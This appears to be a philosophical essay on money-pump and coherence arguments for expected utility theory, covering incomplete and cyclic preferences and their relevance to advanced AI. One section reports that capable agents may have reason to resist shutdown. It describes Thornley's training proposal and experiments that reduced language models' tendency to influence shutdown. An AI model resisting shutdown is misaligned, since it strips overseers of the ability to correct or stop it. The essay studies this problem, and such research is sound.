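Neither umbrellas nor ice cream dominates newspapers. But she could toss a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream. This gives her an average of 5 in both rain and sun, so it dominates newspapers. Let p be the probability of rain. Umbrellas have an expected utility of 10p, ice cream 10(1 − p), and newspapers 4. At least one of the first two figures is always 5 or more, so selling newspapers never maximises expected utility.

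If selling newspapers brought her 6 in either weather, it would be her best choice for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. No mixture of the other two policies would then dominate selling newspapers, because selling umbrellas with chance t gives her 10t in the rain and 10(1 − t) in the sun, and these can't both reach 6. In general, if there are finitely many states and basic policies and the agent can randomise, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

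We assume Completeness and Transitivity when we fill in the table, because putting a number in every cell requires a single ranking of all the outcomes. If the prizes were the egg and the album, their owner could not tell us which number should be larger, and no numbers can represent the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences.

When we counted a coin toss between 10 and 0 as worth 5, we also assumed that the stallholder already values gambles with known odds at their average utility. Given these assumptions, the theorem supplies probabilities for the weather. It is an impressive result about how an agent that meets the assumptions should handle uncertainty, but it gives other agents no reason to start meeting them.

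### Replies to Thornley

Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems of the kind the argument relies on. No theorem implies that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

Some people use the term "coherence theorem" more loosely. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes one class of theorems about dominated strategies and another that only maps orderly behaviour onto a mathematical structure. If the term includes the second class, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem, but then the existence of coherence theorems is no evidence that disorderly agents lose anything.

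In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic objected that nobody lists all of a theorem's assumptions when describing it in plain English. He also offered a short theorem. Let A(w, v) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation w to situation v, which is negative if the agent would have to receive money. Suppose the agent never pays a positive total over a round trip. If it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand money to move from Z back to X, since otherwise it would lose money on the round trip.

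The critic acknowledged that he had assumed Completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It need not even rule out the gap between the egg and the album. Given her two ways of weighing them, the owner would want more than $500 to give up either one for the other. If we set the price of both moves at −500, she would never lose money by trading one for the other and back.

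By the end, Thornley and the critic largely agreed about what mathematicians have proved, but disagreed about whether earlier authors had misdescribed it. The critic said he would have had more sympathy with a call for authors to highlight Completeness, but he advised them to argue for, or openly assume, the claim that an AI system has goals or preferences at all. He also doubted that "dominated strategy" has a clear meaning for someone with intransitive preferences. Thornley answered with the case of an agent that could have had A but ends up with A⁻, which is worse than A in one respect and better in none. That definition covers a cyclic agent who pays a penny for nothing, but it doesn't make her choice of one cup over another a mistake.

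A defender of the claim could also judge agents solely by their final outcomes, as Yudkowsky judges Alice by the fruit she ends up with. He applies the same test to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save both ten-year-olds and seventy-year-olds on a fixed budget. Unless we can view Robert as trading one kind of life for the other at a consistent rate, Yudkowsky argues, he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group and no fewer in the other. (Options too large to fit the budget can blur the rate.)

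This point is substantial and applies even if Robert can't rank the two kinds of life. The owner of the egg faces the same pressure. Suppose she chooses once from A, A⁺ and B, then once from A⁺, B and B⁺, and keeps both prizes. If she takes B and then A⁺, she has an album, an egg and one dollar. If she had taken A⁺ and then B⁺, she would have both items and two dollars. Each of her choices would have been fine by itself, but together they are dominated. To avoid this, she has to coordinate her choices, and every undominated pair fits some fixed exchange rate between eggs and albums.

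Her behaviour over the whole afternoon can therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser's. But she need not have had that exchange rate before she started, and with the same preferences she could have followed a plan that fits a different rate. The defender can therefore describe an efficient course of action, but can't use this to prove that the agent had complete preferences or to predict which way it would trade.

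Final outcomes are also hard to separate from the route an agent took to reach them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline has not pumped her for money, because she wanted the trip. Outcomes must therefore include whatever the agent cares about along the way. But without some limit on what they can include, any behaviour would count as maximising expected utility.

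### Will capable agents come to satisfy the axioms?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky predict that sufficiently capable machines will satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson makes a separate claim, that rationality requires agents to satisfy them. A very capable machine might still violate a requirement of rationality, or training might give it complete preferences even if rationality does not require them.

The prediction depends on there being a money pump for each axiom, and Adam Bales points out that nobody has one for Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. This may seem foolish, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk for its penny, so it has not suffered a certain loss. Bales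 thinks a capable system might well behave like this if, for instance, it gave infinite weight to preventing infinite suffering.

He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every pump that could work on them. Developers and market pressures will make systems more competent, but company boards also face strong competition, and many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. An agent gains nothing from avoiding a pump that nobody will run, and an agent with orderly preferences is still vulnerable to fraud, threats and people who know the stock market better. Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Exact expected-utility calculation is intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail, and the effort of making its preferences orderly could go into something more useful.

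An agent that builds its own successor has a further reason to pass on its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it would have to change at least one of these, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the original agent considers worse.

Bales's point that exploiters are rare is weaker against losses that need no exploiter. Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel on the road between Memphis and Chicago even if nobody profits, and Yudkowsky says that the penny in his examples can stand for wasted time. A system that often defeated its own plans would be less competent, and its developers would have a reason to fix it. Bales accepts a weaker prediction, that pressure for competence will push systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially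 in situations they are likely to meet. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that humans might be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining mistakes.

The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that an entity may escape it entirely by having no preferences that its choices could thwart. An agent with incomplete preferences does have such preferences, but a policy like Thornley's lets it avoid dominated plans. We therefore cannot conclude from the pressure to avoid losses alone that the gaps in its preferences will disappear.

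### Training agents not to resist shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps to prevent the behaviour Omohundro expected from his chess robot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions of a proof he published in 2024. They include transitive preferences, backward induction, and indifference to whether the agent has itself interfered with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions, an agent acts on its preferences between the results of shutting down and carrying on. Many agents would expect to achieve more by carrying on, so they would have a reason to prevent shutdown.

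Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers doing more by noon to doing less by noon, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap, which can survive an improvement to one of the options. An indifferent agent would resist a noon shutdown as soon as the evening offered it anything extra. If capable agents had to complete their preferences to avoid dominated plans, this design would stop working as they became more capable.

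Thornley and colleagues have tested a training method for the proposal. It reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages the agent to vary the length at random while pursuing its goal effectively within each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) reports that simple agents moving around grids learned to do both. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more complex agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Agents trained by two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness than baseline agents. According to the team's summary of the 2026 paper, the probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for the Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the Llama model. We would also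 expect an indifferent agent to choose randomly between lengths, so stronger evidence would be randomness that persists when one length offers slightly more than another.

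## When does a charge of obvious stupidity restate the judge's axioms?

The coffee drinker pays a penny to keep a cup that was already hers, which looks stupid even without a theorem. But a critic who defends this judgment usually relies on four premises: that paying for what one could have kept for free is always a loss, that only final outcomes count, that any preference is worth some small payment, and that preferences that fail in one possible situation are faulty in all. The critic can fairly use any premise that the drinker's own preferences supply. If the critic uses other premises, they may be assuming part of expected utility theory in order to argue that she should accept it.

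### Counting the loss

The drinker prefers A to A⁻, so she agrees that finishing with A⁻ is worse. But her preferences don't determine whether she should still compare A⁻ with A once she foresees that she won't keep A. Johanna Thoma, whose objection Gustafsson reports, argues that the money pump combines two standards of success. On the first, an agent aims at each moment for the prospect she most prefers among those still open, so she should choose by backward induction. On the second, her preferences among the prospects open at the start permanently set her aim, so finishing with A⁻ is a failure. The two standards can conflict for an agent who violates an axiom, such as Independence in Thoma's example.

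Gustafsson replies that we can hold an agent to both standards because they never conflict for anyone who conforms to expected utility theory. On his view, if they conflict for the drinker, that conflict is the irrationality he set out to show. But she could adopt either standard alone without being at fault. If only the open prospects matter, she made no wrong choice. If the initial ones matter, she can follow the uncovered-choice rule, refuse the penny and take B. The standards' agreement for expected-utility maximisers is a reason to adopt both only for someone who already has a reason to maximise expected utility.

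Brian Hedden compares an agent at different moments to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get A⁻ when they could have cooperated and got A. Few people conclude that either player is irrational. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas the drinker has the same preferences at every node and knows what she chose earlier, so she should be able to coordinate with herself. But these shared preferences don't give her earlier and later selves a common goal, because they agree about every pair of cups without having a favourite cup to coordinate on.

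### Can a new description excuse any choice?

Final outcomes are supposed to include everything an agent cares about, so an agent who pays to get back what she had before need not have lost anything. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She keeps returning to the same shirts with less money, but she wears the color she wants each day. Now suppose she has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and for that same Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. If she swaps red for yellow and yellow for green for free, then pays a dollar to swap green for red, she has her original ticket and one dollar less. Even this would not be a loss to someone who enjoyed the swapping and thought it worth a dollar.

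The coffee drinker's version of this defence, which Frederic Schick suggested in 1986, is that she prefers A⁻ to B, but not "A⁻ when A could have been kept". Some descriptions of this kind are plainly legitimate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts Sen's example of a guest who picks one fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle only if we ignore whether she takes the big apple at her host's expense.

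Broome worries that anyone can use this defence. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) illustrates this with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", he has four outcomes in a transitive order. Any cycle can be removed by splitting outcomes in this way, so if we may always do so, nobody can violate Transitivity and the axiom is empty.

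This is a good reply to anyone who defends the drinker by redescription alone. Her choices can succeed by her own lights only if some choice could fail by them. Redescription therefore needs a limit, but it matters where the limit comes from. Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, Maurice may treat staying at home as two outcomes, because refusing the mountains really would be cowardly. Gustafsson would instead merge two outcomes only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that some outcomes may be so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Broome's rule would absurdly merge these outcomes, since it would not be rational to prefer either.

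Applying either rule requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. David Hume held that no preference is irrational by itself, and a moderate Humean objects only to preferences that don't fit together. In Mamou's reconstruction, Broome concludes that this moderate position is untenable, because its defender must either accept that some single preferences are irrational or allow every pattern of choice. If Broome is right, nobody can use Transitivity to criticise choices without also judging what the agent is allowed to care about.

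Gustafsson's rule also presupposes a limited form of transitivity. Being the same outcome is transitive, so the rule makes sense only if the indifference that rationality requires is transitive too. The three cups of coffee seem to be a counterexample, because rationality arguably requires indifference between cups that nobody can tell apart, yet allows a preference for three lumps over one. Gustafsson answers that we can tell one lump from two indirectly, since only the cup with one lump tastes noticeably different from the cup with three. Rationality then doesn't require indifference between neighbouring cups, and all three are different outcomes.

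Filipović argues that rules of this kind end up either too permissive or unjustified. He imagines Maurice staying at home and watching a documentary about mountains, which makes him feel silly if he has just refused to go and see some. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home, and to know that, we must already have decided whether Maurice may reasonably care about it. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat shouldn't.

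James Dreier looked for a limit in the agent's other preferences. He would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". Nobody could offer him this choice, because the alternative to staying at home would then be mountaineering. But if he prefers staying at home when he can do so without cowardice, that preference supports the cycle. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care how the options are paired, his preferences are irrational after all. Mamou objects that the test does not account for Mauricette, who makes the same choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's, but they depend on splitting Rome, rather than home, into two outcomes. Dreier could test every possible split, but then people would have to answer a great many questions about impossible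 choices before we cleared them of irrationality.

Mamou thinks that Broome's argument does not refute the moderate follower of Hume. Standard decision theory starts from a description of the problem that is assumed to include everything relevant to the agent, and it has no test for whether that description is legitimate. But what an agent cares about is a fact about her, so redescription can be limited without the critic imposing the limit. If the coffee drinker really minds paying for a cup that was once free, her other choices should show it. For example, if two cafés offer her identical cups for a penny, and one of them offered her a free cup that morning, she should prefer the other café.

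If the agent shows no sign of caring about the details her longer description adds, the description is only an excuse, and the critic can set it aside without telling her what to care about. If she does care, only a rule like Gustafsson's can support the charge of stupidity, and the critic has to defend the claim that nobody may rationally care about such details.

Filipović prefers to drop finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as Transitivity hold in some domains and not others. Transitivity could then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. A critic who agrees must give up the idea that a given pattern of preferences is either acceptable everywhere or irrational everywhere.

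### Does every preference have a price?

Gustafsson assumes that an agent will pay some small amount for anything they prefer to what they have, because a waiter can't pump someone who never pays. One writer he cites objected in 1974 that the resulting losses are tiny, but Gustafsson agrees with Schick that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough for the argument.

We described the coffee drinker as willing to pay a penny to have one lump instead of two, so her own preferences supply the premise. A miser could have the same cyclic preferences but use them only to break ties. She always takes the cheapest cup, however small the saving, and considers sugar only when the prices are equal. If she also puts hot coffee, quick service and everything else a waiter could spoil ahead of sugar, he cannot get her to give up money or any of these for a swap. Her preferences are still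 cyclic, but to use a money pump against them, a critic must first argue that using a preference only as a tie-breaker is irrational. That claim is close to Continuity, an axiom that also excludes absolute priorities and for which Gustafsson finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

A critic can also use prices to turn milder violations of Transitivity into a cycle. Suppose the drinker who cares about taste and money, but not about her health, can have one lump for free, two for a penny or three for two pennies, and that she would pay two pennies for the difference between one lump and three. She prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because in each case she can't taste the difference and the smaller number is cheaper. But she prefers three lumps to one, because she can taste that difference. The upfront pump now works on her as it does on the original coffee drinker.

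This derivation assumes that someone who is indifferent between X and Y must prefer X to a slightly worse version of Y, such as Y minus a penny. Gustafsson concedes that this is a special case of Transitivity and so assumes part of what he wants to prove. He considers a traveller who seems indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still seems indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. He answers that indifference which persists despite the dollar has the same weakness as a preferential gap, so he can use a version of the precaution pump against the traveller. That pump depends on the claim that options she has already turned down can't settle her choice.

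The premise is harmless for the drinker who cares about taste, because she would give those three answers herself, but the traveller would not. The traveller has a gap rather than an indifference, so telling her that the dollar "must" decide her preference denies that she has a gap.

### Paying to have fewer options

The next dispute is about the earlier agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. This time A costs a penny and C is free. If these are the only options and the gap remains despite the penny, the agent might take either. Now suppose it knows that, after taking C, it could pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, as before. It chooses among whole plans, rejecting any plan if it prefers another plan's result.

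| Plan | Result | Does it prefer another result? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for A at once | A less one penny | no |
| Take C and stop | C | yes, B less one penny |
| Take C and swap once | B less one penny | yes, A less one penny |
| Take C and swap twice | A less two pennies | yes, A less one penny |

It now always pays for A. Discussing a similar case with Thornley, a critic said that such an agent seems to pay to take options away from itself, since it becomes less likely to take the free C when C comes with extra opportunities. The critic thought this was close enough to being dominated that he would keep Transitivity. Thornley agreed that the behaviour is weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he pointed out that the agent never settles on an option when it strictly prefers another it could have had.

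In the original case the agent pays for A, not really for the removal of an option, and the extra options matter because one of them is better than C. Suppose instead that it already holds C and someone offers to cancel the two later swaps for a penny. Accepting would leave it with C less a penny, and it prefers the C it could keep for free, so it would decline under its rule for choosing plans. People do pay to have fewer options when they negotiate, because an opponent may give way to someone who visibly can't compromise, but that doesn't explain this agent's behaviour, since it has no opponent.

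The behaviour looks stupid because it violates the attractive principle that removing options an agent would reject should not change what it may choose. The agent rejects both later swaps, yet removing them makes C acceptable again. For agents that choose maximal options and have no cycles, this principle is equivalent to the transitivity of strict preference. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, the agent must reject B and C when all three are available. By the principle, it must still reject C when we remove B, so it must prefer A to C. Conversely, if strict preference is transitive, the agent prefers some maximal option to each one it rejects, so removing rejected options never changes its choice. The critic's complaint therefore restates the disputed axiom. The restatement may make the axiom more appealing, but it does not show that the agent lost anything.

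### A mixture that has to be better

Another critic of Thornley argued that an agent with a gap between A and B must prefer any mixture of A⁺ and B to getting A for certain. The mixture might give the agent A⁺, which it prefers to A, and could not give it anything it disprefers to A. An agent that settles for A therefore seems to pass up a chance of improvement for no benefit.

Thornley answers with an example about two careers. Let A be a career as an accountant, A⁺ the same career with one more dollar of salary, and B a career as a musician. Someone could reasonably have no preference between A and a gamble that gives a small chance of A⁺ and otherwise B. If she took the gamble, she would very probably become a musician, and the possible extra dollar hardly helps her decide whether she wants that.

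He makes the point precisely with a person who cares about love and money and scores each career on both. One weighting gives love 0.6 and money 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. As with the egg and the album, she prefers a prospect only if both weightings favour it. The scores exaggerate the value of the extra dollar for illustration.

| Prospect | Love | Money | Total if love counts more | Total if money counts more |
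|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| A⁺ | 0 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 10% A⁺, 90% B | 9 | 1.1 | 5.84 | 4.26 |

Both weightings rank A⁺ above A, but they rank A and the mixture differently. The critic's principle treats incomparable options as if they were tied, so the chance of A⁺ can decide the comparison. This version of dominance already gave us a cycle among three gambles over the egg and the album. The same three states of the world determine the outcomes of all three gambles, so the critic was wrong to suspect that the cycle depends on comparing different states at each step.

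He had two better replies. One was that ordinary gaps come from imprecision. A person with slightly imprecise preferences would do better by her own lights if she knew them more precisely, even if the gain is too small to be worth the effort. Thornley accepts that some agents have gaps only because they haven't worked out which ranking is right, but he thinks that others have gaps where there is no right ranking to find. The reply fits the first kind of agent but relies on there being no agents of the second kind.

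The critic's other reply assumes nothing about how A compares with B. Suppose the egg's owner tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, and the dealer's second offer is the egg and a dollar. She keeps the plain egg half the time, and ends up with the album a quarter of the time and the egg and a dollar a quarter of the time. She could instead always accept the album, then keep it with a chance of ¼ and otherwise swap it for the egg and a dollar. Her chance of the album would still be ¼, but she would never end up with the egg without the dollar. She must agree that this is better, since she cares about the dollar. The criticism succeeds against someone who tosses coins, but the critic later acknowledged that it fails against an agent who follows the Caprice Rule, because that agent never keeps the plain egg.

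### One bad café

An agent who accepts the premises about loss, outcomes and payment may still ask why a loss in one imaginary café should count against her everywhere else. Gustafsson answers that rationality should not depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how often anyone meets a money pump. According to Gustafsson, David Christensen made a similar point about Dutch books in 1996. This answer still requires the pump to be possible, which is a substantial assumption.

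Gustafsson considers a case from population ethics. Many people prefer a world of very happy people to a much larger world where everyone's life is barely worth living. They prefer the larger world to an unequal one with the same population and less total welfare, where the original people are very happy and the rest are a little worse off than in the larger world. But they also prefer the unequal world to the first, because it only adds lives worth living. Some philosophers think that a person could not have come into existence through a different causal history. On a strict version of this view, no exploiter could offer the same extra people at different points in a series, so no exploiter could build the upfront pump from this cycle. Gustafsson rejects the view, partly because it would be odd to think that each of us could die in only one way. But someone who holds it can keep the cycle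 and accept all his other premises.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz compares his pump with a Dutch book against people who violate Reflection, roughly the principle that your present confidence should match the confidence you expect to have later. He uses the comparison to question whether exploitability always proves irrationality. Suppose someone knows that two glasses of wine will make her overconfident about her driving. She is right not to adopt that confidence now, but a persistent bookmaker could profit from the difference between her sober and tipsy odds. We can defend her by blaming the wine rather than her present doubts. The coffee drinker has no such excuse because her preferences never change, but the wine example still shows that a possible loss is not always evidence of a mistake in the attitudes that lead to it.

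### Embarrassment and contradiction

A critic can also ask the agent whether she accepts the premises once she understands them. Filipović cites the economist Itzhak Gilboa among those who justify the axioms by their intuitive plausibility. Gilboa has also proposed a test that lets the agent judge for herself, in which a way of choosing is irrational for her if she would feel embarrassed by it after someone had explained the analysis to her.

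Many people would probably fail this test if they paid for coffee they already owned, and Tversky's subjects, who were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, might have been embarrassed to see their choices. If so, the charge is internal, because the agent herself endorses the standard on reflection. But embarrassment doesn't determine what she should change. The coffee drinker could give up her cycle, or keep it and stop choosing by backward induction. The egg's owner may be embarrassed that she paid a dollar for nothing, but not that she can't rank a wedding album against a Fabergé egg. And someone who has heard the case for Transitivity and keeps her cycle without embarrassment passes the test, even if she looks foolish to the person who explained it.

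The critic might instead stop predicting losses. Brian Skyrms and Christensen treat a Dutch book as a dramatic way to display an inconsistency already present in the bettor's attitudes. The bettor with the two weather tickets, for example, put two different values on the same pair. On this reading, objections that exploiters are rare or can be avoided are irrelevant.

This reading suits beliefs about the weather better than it suits cyclic preferences, as we saw with David Lewis's version. Suppose each preference in the coffee drinker's cycle has strength 1 on Fishburn's measure φ. The three exchanges that take her from A to C, to B and back to A then have a total value of 3, while the whole trip exchanges A for A and has a value of φ(A, A) = 0. She has put two values on the same trip only if the values of successive exchanges must add up, so that φ(X, Y) + φ(Y, Z) = φ(X, Z). Strengths with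 this property always come from a utility function. If we fix any option Z and define u(X) as φ(X, Z), then φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y). Requiring her to add up her exchanges therefore amounts to requiring her to have a utility function.

The critic has even less inconsistency to dramatise in the preferences of the egg's owner. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar and does not rank either against the album, so she has not valued the same thing in two different ways.

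### Infinite series of offers

We can test a standard of success by applying it to someone with faultless preferences. Suppose her preferences are complete and transitive, and she always wants more money. An exploiter announces an infinite series of offers, each adding a dollar to what she has. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the money, but if she accepts every offer, she must give it all back and pay another dollar. Gustafsson discusses this case because critics have used it to argue that money pumps prove too much.

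However many offers she plans to accept, she would prefer a plan to accept one more. She prefers any of these plans to never stopping. So whichever plan she considers, she prefers another available plan, even though she could be a perfect expected-utility maximiser. The table shows which standards she and the coffee drinker could meet by following some available plan.

| Standard | Orderly agent, infinite series | Coffee drinker, upfront pump |
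|---|---|---|
| Never follow a dispreferred plan | no | no |
| Never take a souring when the original was available | no | yes |
| Never pay for what you could have kept by walking away | yes | yes |

Suppose preferences are irrational in every situation if they could lead an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one. Then if following a dispreferred plan violated such a requirement, it would be irrational always to want more money. The ban on taking a souring has the same consequence, because stopping with ten dollars is a souring of stopping with eleven. Gustafsson therefore relies on the narrower Principle of Unexploitability, which distinguishes missing a gain from paying for nothing. This principle doesn't imply that the egg's owner is irrational to keep a plain egg when she could have had an egg and a dollar.

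A critic who also wants to condemn missed gains could apply the broader standard only where some available plan meets it. This restriction excuses the orderly agent in the infinite series, but it also excuses the coffee drinker, since she prefers another plan to each of her four plans in the upfront pump. The standard still applies to the egg's owner, who always has a plan that meets it in a finite tree without chance.

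Gustafsson still has to show that the orderly agent won't accept every offer and end up paying. Suppose rationality required her to accept them all. She would foresee at the first offer that accepting it would lead to a loss she could avoid by refusing. She should then refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that she isn't even permitted to accept them all, he adds a rule against any move that might rationally lead to something worse than every result of the alternative.

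The rule does not tell her when to stop. She also can't always take the first way out of such a series, because an exploiter could charge her one dollar at the start to avoid a series that would cost her two dollars if she never stopped. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she discard any reason for a plan if she would no longer find that reason compelling when the time came to act on it. A plan to stop after a thousand offers fails this test because nothing is special about a thousand. Refusing to pay for what she can keep for free passes the test, so she should leave with what she had at the start. Someone who arbitrarily chose to stop after a thousand offers, and did, would leave a thousand dollars richer, but she would have to turn down another dollar at the next offer even though she would prefer to have it.
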